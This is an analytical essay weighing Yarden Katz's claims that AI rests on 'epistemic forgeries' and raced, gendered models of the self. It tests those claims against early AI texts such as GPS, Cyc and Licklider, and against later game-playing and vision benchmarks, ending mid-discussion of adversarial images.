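# Yarden Katz on AI's "epistemic forgeries" and models of the self

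## Who Yarden Katz is and what he calls an epistemic forgery

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer programs for tasks usually thought to require thinking, such as proving theorems, recognising faces or playing chess. Because the field describes its programs as intelligent, a claim about what they achieve is also, at least by implication, a claim about people. In *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), Yarden Katz argues that the field draws much of its authority from three false claims of this kind, which he calls epistemic forgeries ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge): that AI captures a universal intelligence, that it equals or surpasses human thought, and that it reaches truth on its own. He finds that these claims rest on what he calls models of the self, which are claims, stated in print or built into a program, about what kind of being a person is and what thinking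 consists of. He argues that the person in these models is white, male and individualist, and that the field presents him as representing everyone.

### An insider's route

Katz worked in AI before he began criticizing it. The earliest entries in the *Publications* list on his website are about description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts about categories and drawing conclusions from them. One paper presents Pellet, a program that draws such conclusions automatically. Another is about belief revision, or how a set of statements should change when new information contradicts it.

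Katz then built a computational model of part of the mind with Goodman and other colleagues. In *Modeling Semantic Cognition as Logical Dimensionality Reduction* (2008), they asked how people represent and acquire their everyday theories of the world. They treated a theory as a compressed description, in which a few laws and core facts yield many observations. For example, someone who knows who everyone's parents are, and what a grandparent is, doesn't need to memorise who the grandparents are.

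He earned his doctorate in cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), though his research there dealt with how cells regulate their genes in the developing nervous system and in cancer. Later papers concern biochemical circuits that carry out probabilistic inference, the weighing of uncertain evidence. He was a fellow in systems biology at Harvard Medical School when the book came out, and by 2022 he was teaching American culture and digital studies at the University of Michigan.

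### Four terms

The book covers several traditions, including computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, or information processing. A computationalist holds that recognising a friend across the street is fundamentally the same sort of process as adding 27 and 15 by carrying the one.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Given the statements that every penguin is a bird and every bird has feathers, a symbolic program such as Pellet deduces that penguins have feathers.

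In connectionist AI, engineers build a neural network instead of writing such rules. The network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it thousands of labelled photographs, and after each error a training procedure alters the numbers slightly, until the network labels most of the birds correctly.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. A program learning a video game, for example, tries out moves, and training makes the moves that raised the score more likely. The method clearly resembles behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by rewards and punishments, without reference to inner states.

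### From a scientific complaint to a political one

Katz wrote about that family resemblance well before the book. In April 2012 he interviewed the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had helped to end behaviourism's dominance in psychology. In his introduction to *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, Katz (2012) explained that Chomsky thought AI's statistical methods had brought behaviourism back in a more sophisticated form. Chomsky gave the example of a computer that processes endless video of what happens outside a window. It might predict what comes next better than any physics department could, without teaching anyone any physics.

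At that point, Katz himself was asking what makes a scientific explanation satisfying. He described AI as a field that had begun with the real scientific problem of how intelligence works. He does not mention race, gender or military funding in his introduction.

Five years later, Katz (2017) argued in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* that technology companies had relabelled the statistical analysis of large data sets as "AI" as the public grew uneasy about surveillance. He found that the share of papers mentioning "artificial intelligence" at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. He also listed eleven academics whom companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple had recruited to head AI laboratories. These findings show that the label spread and that companies recruited academics, but they are weaker evidence of motive, since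 researchers whose methods had started to work might also have adopted the grander name.

In the 2017 paper, Katz made a concession that is easy to forget when reading the book. He did not deny that people perform sophisticated computations, or that formal models can usefully capture some aspects of thought. He objects to treating those aspects as the whole of thought, and to researchers' lack of interest in the social conditions under which people think.

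The book keeps this criticism and makes it part of a larger argument about whiteness. Katz uses "whiteness" to mean a shifting ideology that maintains white power, rather than skin colour. One of his examples is his grandfather, a dark-skinned Jew from Algeria. The Jewish community he joined in Palestine in 1949 hardly counted him as white, yet he came closer to whiteness by marrying a blonde woman, running a respected shop and looking down on those below him. Katz argues that AI serves white power by advancing the projects of states and corporations. He also argues that AI resembles whiteness in form, because it is a hollow label that its users reshape as their needs change. The epistemic forgeries belong mainly to the first claim, since they are part of how AI serves political ends.

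### The definition and where it comes from

Katz defines epistemic forgeries as fictions "about knowledge and human thought" that help AI to function as a technology of power. To count as one, a claim must be both untrue and useful to someone with power. A harmless error about how memory works would not qualify, and strictly, neither would a true claim, even if a company exploited it.

The two conditions require different evidence. Examining a system can help show whether a claim about it is false, but only history can show how the claim was useful. Under this definition, a boast that was false in 2020 would also stop being a forgery if it later came true, even though it would be just as useful to the people who make it.

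It is less clear whether an epistemic forgery requires anyone to lie. Katz told Roberto Sirvent (2020) in *BAR Book Forum* that the basis of AI's supposed power is "a series of lies". The book's definition is milder and doesn't include intent, so a researcher who sincerely believes in universal intelligence can still pass on the forgery.

Katz takes the word "forgery" from the political theorist Cedric Robinson. In *Forgeries of Memory and Meaning*, as Katz recounts, Robinson examined how theatre, film, painting and even cooking produced changing images of black people, and how those images helped to construct whiteness. Racial science had a special place among these forgeries because it offered a "scientific" basis for relations of power. It made social arrangements that matched its rankings seem legitimate and others seem in need of change. Robinson also considered the idea that scientific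 knowledge stands above politics a forgery. Katz sees the same pattern in AI when experts announce that machines with human-level intelligence will force society to reorganise, so that a theory of the mind again seems to dictate a social order. The parallel is suggestive, but it concerns function and does not by itself establish that any particular program carries a racial idea of the person.

Katz takes his way of reading from the novelist Toni Morrison. Her 1988 lecture "Unspeakable Things Unspoken" dealt with the American literary canon, the books that critics treat as great and universal. Morrison asked what an author had to do to keep African Americans out of a book written in a society full of their presence, and what the effort did to the book. She thought this mattered more than why African Americans were missing from the canon. She looked for "ghosts in the machine", the unsummoned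 presences that distort a text and may also make it work. Katz reads programs this way, along with the diagrams, papers and publicity around them, asking how each passes for universal and where it fails to. This method is fairly demanding, because the critic has to find the trace of a programmer's identity in the work rather than just point out that he was a white man.

The historian of computing Alison Adam had already looked for such traces. In *Artificial Knowing*, a study of gender and AI, she argued that researchers of every school sought a "view from nowhere". Katz uses the phrase for the pretence that a description of intelligence shows no trace of the people or society that produced it. Stephen Downes, commenting on the 2017 paper, said he would have credited the phrase to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it as the title of a 1986 book. Downes is right about the wording, but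 Nagel was asking how a person can combine an objective view of the world with their own perspective within it. Adam made the charge that AI researchers only pretend to such objectivity.

### The three forgeries and how they hang together

Katz lists three epistemic forgeries. The first is the view from nowhere, the presumption that AI systems represent a universal intelligence unmarked by social context and politics. The second is the claim that these systems have matched or exceeded the capacities of human thought. The third is the claim that they arrive at truth "on their own", while their makers merely set up the conditions and let the computation run.

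Katz says outright that the idea of machines exceeding human thought presupposes a universal intelligence. A machine can overtake people in this general sense only if both can be placed on a single scale. Narrower claims don't require such a scale. A program can beat every human champion at the board game Go without there being any single thing called intelligence, and counting its wins takes no theory of the mind. The universal scale becomes necessary when someone concludes from those wins that the machine thinks better than people do. Katz directs much of his criticism at that inference.

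Katz calls the idea that AI reaches truth on its own "more elusive". He presents it as a companion to the promise of human-level intelligence, which computers keep failing to fulfil. But it also draws on the other two ideas. People would have no reason to defer to AI's results unless these were better than what people could reach by deliberating together, and a process that seems to be a force of nature has no author whose point of view might need examining. Experts are left to prepare the conditions, while everyone else adapts to results that nobody can decipher. Gregory Laynor writes in a review of *Artificial Whiteness* that it is as if AI's developers were not responsible for the conditions they set.

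Katz draws on Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his field. Weizenbaum compared a large program to a bureaucracy whose parts have come together somewhat haphazardly and dispute one another's jurisdiction, and he noted that often even the programmers cannot trace how the program reached a decision. Katz accepts this description but denies that it excuses anyone, because people still decide what counts as data, when an output is correct and when the software needs revision.

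### Why exposure is not enough

Katz says that his book about AI's forgeries is not meant as an exposé, and he takes his reason from Edward Said's study of Orientalism, the Western tradition of scholarship and writing about "the Orient". Said warned against thinking of Orientalism as a structure of lies that would disappear once somebody told the truth. He thought it more valuable as a sign of European and Atlantic power than as a truthful discourse about the Orient. Katz likewise treats AI as a mirror of the political projects of its practitioners and backers, rather than as a truthful account of human thought or a technology for reproducing it.

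Robinson's explanation is that societies built on white supremacy hold themselves together with a "makeshift patchwork" of law, science and other learning, which changes whenever resistance makes the old version impossible to maintain. A patch can be useful without being accurate or consistent, and when critics discredit one, another takes its place. Katz thinks this has happened in AI, where neural networks replaced hand-written rules but the promises remained. Laynor quotes him as writing, "New computational engines come with old epistemic forgeries."

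If AI's usefulness to power does not depend on its being true, then evidence about whether a program works does little to prove or refute the political thesis. This position is also in tension with the account Katz gave in 2012, in which the field grew out of a scientific question. The two can be reconciled, since a researcher may pursue that question sincerely while a military sponsor pays for other reasons. But then the flat statement that AI is not an attempt at a truthful account of thought is too strong for at least some people in the field.

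For a related reason, Katz gives little room to the humanist complaint that AI insults human depth. His example is the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who visited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at MIT in 1960 and later reproached himself for having been impressed. Sacks came to think that AI could at best perform "Pavlov's puppet theater". Katz agrees, and objects only that contrasting the literary imagination with the cold machine explains little about how AI works politically.

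### Since the book

In DigiLabour's *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, an interview given after the book appeared, Katz made his charge against universality more concrete. He made the testable claim that computing systems depend on people who label their data, and that different labellers will produce different results. He also asked whether computation should exist at all, and left collectives to work out the answer.

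His next long treatment of the subject was an essay. Katz (2022), in *Intelligence Under Racial Capitalism*, traced a line from eugenics through IQ testing to Coursera, the online learning company that the AI researchers Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng founded in 2012. Its most useful passage for the argument about the self concerns a 2009 textbook on probabilistic reasoning by Koller and Nir Friedman. In the book's running example a professor infers a student's intelligence, which is either "low" or "high". The model assumes that 70 per cent of people have low intelligence. A highly intelligent student has an 80 per cent chance of a high score on the SAT, the American college admission test, and a student of low intelligence has a 5 per cent chance. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a high scorer is highly intelligent:

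(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

One good score raises the estimate from 30 to about 87 per cent. Katz sees an old eugenic premise in these numbers, a worthy minority set against a stupid majority. The percentages are weak evidence for that, since a teaching example needs some figures and others would have worked as well. The example's structure is more revealing, because it treats intelligence as a single hidden quantity inside the student, makes the test score depend on nothing else, and includes no variable for schooling or family income. These assumptions behind the calculation are a model of the self in Katz's sense.

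The magazine *Monthly Review* published the essay in September 2022 but had accepted it in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT made language models (systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) widely familiar. *Publications* lists only one newer work, an essay on Passover and resistance to eugenics, and no title on the list concerns language models. The systems Katz examined in the book range from the logic programs of the 1950s to the game-playing and image-captioning programs of the 2010s, so anyone who applies his idea of epistemic forgeries to chatbots is extending his argument and has to supply the evidence.

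## Evidence from texts: whose thinking the early programs described

Katz's case for the first forgery, the view from nowhere, rests mainly on what early computing researchers wrote and drew. If they took themselves as the model for everyone, their papers and diagrams should show it. Katz looks for evidence of this in a magazine article by an important funder of AI research and in the work of two researchers who tried to build a general problem solver.

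### The man at the console

In 1962 the psychologist Joseph Licklider took charge of computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. He supported several leading AI groups, including Minsky's at MIT and one that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon ran in Pittsburgh. In *The Computer as a Communication Device*, Licklider and Taylor (1968) predicted that people would soon communicate better through a machine than face to face. They thought people communicate by comparing "mental models", their private pictures of a shared subject. For example, two members of a project may have different ideas of how far along it is. A computer can put both pictures on a screen, where everyone can inspect and change them.

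One of the article's cartoons shows two men in suits, one thinking of a woman in a bikini and the other of a bicycle. After they communicate, one pictures the bikini hanging on the bicycle, and the other pictures the woman bent over two wheels, with her body as the frame. Katz concludes that the "Man" in such texts, who supposedly stands for all humankind, is a particular kind of man for whom women are sexual objects.

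The cartoon is weak evidence by itself, because the joke may have been an illustrator's. Magazines often commission such drawings, and History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET* calls the article's many cartoons "whimsical". The article's text supports Katz better. Licklider and Taylor expected the typical user to be an executive, scientist or engineer, and they priced the service by "one man's share" of a processor. Each user would have a program called OLIVER, which would know whom he found prestigious and buffer him from the demanding world. They expected readers to object that this was a secretary's job, and replied that secretaries would have OLIVERs too.

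The two men did notice that their user was privileged. They asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right, and warned that a network for a favoured few could widen intellectual inequality. They were also fairly open about the military side, which Katz thinks the office scenario disguised as civilian. They mentioned that ARPA was planning a network of 14 computers, and discussed how governments try to model an opponent during an international crisis.

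The bigger problem is that the article is about a communication network and doesn't claim that any program has a universal intelligence. Katz connects the article to AI through Licklider's funding, and writes that the builders of early AI systems had to pass off this white, masculine and militarised perspective as universal. But Newell and Simon devised their General Problem Solver in 1957, five years before Licklider joined ARPA. The article is good evidence of one sponsor's outlook, but it can't explain that program's design.

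### How the General Problem Solver worked

The General Problem Solver (GPS) searches for a way from a starting state to a goal. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists its parts: a set of states, operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding the differences between states, and a table that links each difference to operators that may reduce it. The program uses a method psychologists call means-ends analysis. It compares the present state with the goal and picks an operator that would reduce the difference. If something prevents it from using that operator, it makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and repeats the comparison.

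Kjellerstrand's *GPS School problem in Picat* reproduces an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming. A parent wants to get a son to school. The son is at home, so the difference is one of place, and driving would remove it. But the car's battery is dead, so getting the car working becomes a subgoal. A repair shop can install a battery once it knows about the problem and has been paid. To explain the problem, the parent has to telephone the shop, which requires finding its number. The finished plan reverses this order: look up the number, telephone the shop, explain the problem, pay, let the shop install the battery, and drive to school.

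The example assumes a household with a car, a telephone and money for repairs, but the programmer puts those assumptions in the list of states and operators, not in the search method. The same method could plan a journey by mule. It could look universal partly because a person had already decided, before the search began, what the situation was, which actions were possible and what counted as success.

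Newell and Simon hoped that the General Problem Solver (GPS) could solve any suitably described problem. Norvig, in his chapter *GPS*, calls this vision "grandiose" and quotes Simon's announcement that "there are now in the world machines that think". According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, Norvig also lists many reasons why the program is less general than it looks. One is the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a program first puts A on B, it must take A off again to move B onto C. If it first puts B on C, A is trapped under both. Either way, a program that finishes one subgoal before starting the next has to undo its work.

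Katz quotes a 1992 AI textbook's admission about GPS, "We Lied about the G". He follows Adam in arguing that researchers blamed the failure on a clumsy implementation and left the underlying research on human thought largely unquestioned. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), however, Newell worked increasingly on the limitations that kept GPS and its sister programs from becoming a wholly general theory. He was willing to revise the program, but he didn't give up the aim of a general theory.

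### The students behind the theory

Newell and Simon published their full account of thinking in the book *Human Problem Solving* (1972). In an article of the same name, based on the book's last chapter, Simon and Newell (1971) described a person working on a problem as an information-processing system. The system searches a "problem space", the set of situations it might reach, one step at a time and with a short-term memory that holds only a few symbols. They stated explicitly that a few such characteristics are the same across all tasks and all human problem solvers.

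Simon and Newell's evidence came from people who thought aloud while they played chess, proved theorems in logic or solved letter puzzles. In one puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and the solver knows that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining digits, yet many people finish within ten minutes because they begin with the columns that leave the least choice. In the last column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. The people they studied found the other digits in roughly the same order.

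Adam objected that so few people, and such similar ones, could not represent humanity. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, quote her description of them as "technically educated, young, male, probably middle-class, probably white" students doing rather unnatural tasks at one American university. Katz uses her sentence to criticize GPS, while Keyes and Creel present it as a criticism of Soar, a later project that Newell also led. The criticism probably applies to both. Adam places the students around 1970 and Soar dates from the 1980s, so Soar seems to have inherited its evidence from the earlier research.

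Simon and Newell's explanation gave them a partial defence. If the order of the steps follows from the structure of the sum, anyone with a limited memory who adds in columns will tend towards that order, whatever their background. But this covers only people who have learned column addition and agree to attempt the sum. It doesn't explain how someone comes to see a situation as a problem of this kind, and Simon and Newell admitted that their answers on that question were "fragmentary and conjectural". Schooling and upbringing would presumably matter most at that stage.

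Ohlsson (2012), who trained in the method in Pittsburgh, makes a related criticism in *The Problems with Problem Solving*. The method reconstructed each person's own problem space and strategy, but it had no systematic way to combine the results from different people, and the search for general strategies failed. Ohlsson still regards search through a problem space as central to what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, though seriously incomplete. That matters because, on Katz's definition, a forgery has to be untrue. The theory holds up fairly well for puzzles but becomes doubtful when its makers extend it to thought in general, as Simon and Newell did almost in passing when they remarked that the spaces for "the problem called 'life'" are immensely larger than those for chess.

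### Candour or a slip

In the 1972 book, Newell and Simon wrote that they were studying "intelligent adults in our own culture". They largely set aside perception, movement and personality, paid little attention to learning and none to child development, and left out activities that last for days or years. Katz thinks they undermine their claim to a view from nowhere here by revealing their own standpoint and how much of life they have to ignore.

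However, an honest scientist would write much the same sentence. Katz has a better case in a later passage, where Newell and Simon describe these restrictions as "a central focus, not a set of boundaries". This suggests that they expected the framework to cover everything else without much change. They were overconfident about how widely it applied, but anyone who calls this a forgery has to acknowledge that they stated the limits of their evidence in the same book.

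Katz also examines the book's diagram "Dimensions of Human Variation". It includes a "phylogenetic scale", or ladder of species, with "Man" at the top, then "Primates" and "Monkeys". A box for variation between cultures lists "U.S.", "French" and "Chinese", and a box for variation between individuals lists "Student", "Worker" and "Hippie". Katz reads all three as rankings from superior to inferior.

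The ladder of species is a ranking, since the authors call it a scale. It is a careless one, because people and monkeys are both primates. The other two are lists of examples, and any list has to start somewhere. Newell and Simon may simply have started with their own country and the students in their laboratory because these were closest to them. To show that they were ranking people, Katz would need a passage in which they expect thinking to get worse further down the list, but he offers only the arrangement on the page. Even if they were ranking people, race would explain only part of the order, because it doesn't separate Americans from the French or students from hippies.

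The more modest reading still partly supports Katz. Two American professors treated their own surroundings as the starting point and everyone else as a variation, which is a recognisable form of the view from nowhere. They could do this without believing that the Chinese or hippies think badly.

### From rules to experts to data

The most celebrated AI programs of the 1980s were expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules. GPS had modeled the self as someone who pursues goals by reasoning, but expert systems modeled it as someone who possesses knowledge that an interviewer can draw out and write down. A doctor might explain how she chooses a dose, and a specialist in encoding would turn her explanation into rules. AI researchers built the software and trained the encoders.

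Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, applied this approach to common sense. As Keyes and Creel recount, its engineers hand-entered facts they thought everyone knew. One was that American drivers are unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the speed limit. The engineers labelled this knowledge, though they also had a label for belief. Adam objected that the chance of a ticket varies with the driver's race, gender and age, and the type of car.

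This is better evidence than the students or the cartoon, because the trace is inside the program and anyone can check the claim against police records. But it is limited, because one group may be twice as likely as another to get a ticket and still be unlikely to get one. The builders were again partly candid, naming the overall picture "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

Neural networks, which became prominent in AI in the late 1980s and early 1990s, did not need the encoders. Katz calls the self of this period a "radically empiricist machine", one that begins as a blank slate and learns everything from data. This view makes it easier to claim that a system reached its results on its own. Keyes and Creel find that the earlier problem remains, because developers take much of their data from sources such as Wikipedia and the photo-sharing site Flickr, which cover some people's knowledge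 far better than others'.

Katz concludes that every version of AI has offered a racialised, classed and gendered model of the self, relied on the same major forgeries and served the same imperial and capitalist agenda. The texts support some parts of this claim better than others. The charge of individualism holds up well for GPS, Cyc and the early neural networks. In all three, thinking happens inside a single processor, and other people appear as sources of information or as means to an end, like the shop that installs the battery. Adam's evidence about sex and race concerns symbolic programs and doesn't automatically carry over to networks that learned from other material. Researchers can measure whose values today's language models reflect.

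### From narrow to white and masculine

Besides calling these models narrow, Katz told Sirvent that they "commit to white male superiority and individualism" and place abstract puzzle-solving above nearly every other aspect of life. There is direct evidence of the sex of the people who took part in the experiments and of those Licklider and Taylor had in mind. Adam had to infer the students' race. She concluded that they were probably white from the cost of attending a fairly elite university, and she was very likely right. But knowing who took part doesn't tell us whether their race or sex affected how they solved the puzzles. To find out, researchers would have had to give the same puzzles to other groups and compare the results.

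The puzzles contain a clearer racial trace. Ohlsson mentions that Simon and a colleague studied one called Missionaries and Cannibals. Both groups have to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The story is a colonial cliché, and a reader using Morrison's method would notice it immediately. But the puzzle is older than AI, and a program would solve it the same way whatever the two groups were called.

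According to *AI and Blackness* (2021), whiteness defines "the Human" by default, and so it often defines the goals that designers set for AI systems. If so, a text based on a white model of the person would not need to mention race. But a researcher who thought race irrelevant to letter puzzles would not mention it either, so we can't tell from the omission alone which explanation is right.

A rival explanation is that Newell and Simon were following the customs of psychology. Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about humanity from studies of Western students, including in research unrelated to computers. *Beyond Newton* traces this to an assumption, found in most of cognitive science, that findings are legitimate only if they hold for all human beings. Cross-cultural researchers have criticized this assumption for at least half a century, but it has survived because it settles the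 awkward question of how widely a finding must apply before it counts as science.

Katz could accept most of that. He says that claims to universality run through Western science and literature, and the librarian Jasmine Clark, who reviewed his book favourably, thinks many of its criticisms apply well beyond AI. A custom may also serve power without anyone intending it to. But the rival explanation weakens the claim that the problem is specific to AI, and it fits "Western" better than "white". Later writers tend not to distinguish the two. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) uses Katz's conclusion about the perspective of a "Western white male" to support an argument about Western knowledge and values.

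### Whiteness as an ideology and as a form

Katz's main answer is to look for whiteness, as an ideology, in what AI does and in how the label is used. In American law, for example, officials used the category "white" to decide who could become a citizen, but changed its definition to suit the occasion. They refused citizenship to people of Japanese origin because they were not "Caucasian". They also refused it to Indians whom anthropologists classed as Caucasian, because they were not "white".

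Katz sees the same combination in AI. Early researchers did not count neural networks as AI, and later ones put them at the centre of the field. No technical definition covers both periods, and he argues that the needs of states and corporations explain the changes. This is why he thinks AI copies the form of whiteness as well as serving it. If he is right, his thesis doesn't depend on finding a white man's habits of thought inside GPS, but the readings of GPS also give it little support.

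Reviewers have mostly welcomed the argument. Laynor concedes that explaining AI through Morrison, Herman Melville and W. E. B. Du Bois "might seem outlandish", but finds the result a much-needed challenge to the mystique of the label. Clark praises Katz for using terms such as white supremacy without vagueness. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile critique of Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's paper *The Whiteness of AI*, objects that this kind of work is heavy on anecdote and light on statistics. The objection partly applies to Katz as well, since a few well-chosen texts can't show how common an attitude was. Someone could find out by taking a random sample of AI papers from each decade and recording whom their examples and experiments involved.

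A deeper problem is that Katz's thesis fits almost any outcome. On his account, AI is serving power as before if it stays the same and adapting as whiteness does if it changes. When companies recruit more black researchers, he sees a progressive veneer. He describes the field's angry response to outside critics as "white fragility", the educator Robin DiAngelo's term for white people's defensiveness under racial stress. Those critics included the mathematician James Lighthill, who called the general-purpose robot "a mirage". Katz acknowledges that such critics were not objecting to whiteness, so it is hard to see where the racial stress came from, and researchers in any field tend to resent people who threaten their funding.

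The resemblance in form is also less distinctive than Katz suggests. "Innovation" and "sustainability" are vague labels too, and their meanings shift with the interests of whoever is paying. To set AI apart from them, Katz has to rely on his other claim, that AI serves white power, which requires evidence about particular institutions and projects.

Katz holds that states and corporations steer what counts as AI. This account could be tested if it ruled something out. A historian could look for changes in the label that went against its sponsors' interests, or that followed a technical result before any sponsor had asked for the change. Neural networks would be a good place to start, because some researchers kept working on them while the field's leaders refused to call them AI.

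## Evidence from tests: do machines match human thought?

The second forgery Katz describes is the claim that AI systems have matched or exceeded the capacities of human thought. Old papers and diagrams can show whom AI researchers had in mind, but judging this claim requires testing their programs. In his chapter *Epistemic Forgeries*, Katz complains that commentators often make the claim without naming any system. He then discusses the most celebrated systems of the 2010s, which played games and described photographs. Most of the tests he cites come from cognitive and computer scientists, and he adds one of his own.

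### Thirty-eight days against two hours

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks to play 49 Atari games. Its system, DQN, received only the screen pixels and the score. It learned to estimate how many points each joystick move would eventually bring, and it reached human level or better on 29 of the games.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake and colleagues examined Frostbite, a game that DQN played badly. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must reach it before time runs out. DQN practised for the equivalent of 924 hours, or about 38 days, and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent of the professional's score, but they learned slowly. The first of these still scored close to random play after two hours. Two of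 the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game with years of experience and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. The gap in practice time therefore reflects differences in prior knowledge as well as in how people and DQN learn.

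Katz puts more weight on their prediction that changing the colours or goals of a game would have "devastating consequences" for the network unless someone retrained it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested much of it by altering Atari games, mostly in ways that made them easier. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball. Trained programs relied on the position of that paddle instead of the ball's, so they played worse when the opponent stood still. Every program did significantly worse across the full set of changes, while the 128 people in the study kept up their scores on many of the altered games.

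The result mostly supports Katz, though "devastating" is too strong for one program, IMPALA, which still averaged above expert human scores on the altered games. The alterations also affected the games' appearance and gameplay, not their goals. Katz's point about goals follows from the training method, which ties the network to a single score, whereas a person can decide to lose as quickly as possible or to beat a friend by only a little.

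### What AlphaGo was given

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Katz quotes the company's description of its Go system as "completely tabula rasa", a blank slate, and objects that DeepMind had built in the rules of Go. But he treats two programs as one. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that the earlier versions first trained on thousands of human games. Only AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

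Even AlphaGo Zero started with some built-in knowledge. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues listed what they had supplied: the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to the 19-by-19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They added that someone would have to replace these items before the program could learn a different game. This supports Katz's remark that AlphaGo would probably fail on a board of another size. But the paper's abstract mentions the rules, which weakens his complaint that they are "typically glossed over". The complaint fits the publicity better, because Silver and Hassabis told the public that the network began by knowing nothing about Go, and didn't mention the rules.

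Katz's more general point is about inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one pattern over others that fit the same data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may expect 16, because each number doubles, or 14, because the gaps grow by two. Both patterns fit the data, so every learner needs some bias to choose between them, and Katz is right that no learning system can literally be a blank slate. But people have biases too, though theirs may differ from those of machines. Lake and colleagues describe two-month-old infants who expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to vanish.

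The objection about rules was already somewhat weaker when the book came out. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of how moves change a game and plans with that instead of with supplied rules. It was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and had the best Atari results of its time. People still chose the games and decided what counted as winning.

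Later research on Go gives Katz better support. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help, and the weakness persisted after KataGo was trained against the attack. The strongest Go programs had evidently mastered the game less thoroughly than their victories over champions suggested.

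### Later players

A year after Katz's book appeared, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, gave a program about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Their program, EfficientZero, builds on MuZero and gets more out of each hour by learning to predict what the screen will show next. They compared it with a human player who had also practised for two hours, using this formula:

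(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 per cent and the human player 100 per cent. EfficientZero averaged 194 per cent, with a median of 109 per cent, and beat the human in 14 games. So on about half the games, the advantage in learning speed that Katz had cited was gone. The average owes a lot to a few games, such as Breakout, where the program reached about 1,430 per cent. On Frostbite it did terribly:

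(296.3 − 65.2) ÷ (4,334.7 − 65.2) ≈ 0.05

*NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on another learning method, lists 3,377 as the best Frostbite score among the programs it compares after the same amount of play. That is much closer to the human score, but still below it.

All these programs train from scratch on each game. The general-purpose models of 2026 bring much prior knowledge to a new game, as Lake and colleagues thought a humanlike learner should, but early in the year they played badly. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on games adapted from popular ones, and the best models scored less than 10 per cent of the human average on most of them. In *AtariBench* (2026), Fu, Huo and colleagues had models from early that year choose moves in 20 Atari games, and paused the game while each model chose. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving. Programs trained on a single game came first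 in 14 of the 16 games that allowed a comparison.

Models have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by people new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software around it. With software adapted to OpenAI's own system, it scored 99.9 per cent, according to EconoTimes (2026).

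OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier jump largely to letting a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. A sceptic might credit the surrounding software rather than the model, but people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting a model do the same hardly seems unfair. Anyone who still argues that machines can't learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do needs newer evidence than DQN, and will probably find it in fast action games rather than puzzles.

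### Armadillos in the noise

For vision, Katz cites an experiment in which a neural network confidently labelled static as an armadillo. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They started with images made of random pixels and changed some of the pixels at random, thousands of times over, keeping each new version that raised the network's confidence in a category.

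The network was harder to fool with pure static than Katz's summary suggests. After 20,000 rounds, static images had produced 99 per cent confidence in only 45 of the 1,000 categories. Images built from regular patterns did much better, with a median confidence of 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds. These often contained part of the real object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The network had apparently learned which features distinguish baseballs from the other categories, and could identify a baseball from those features even when the image didn't show the whole ball.

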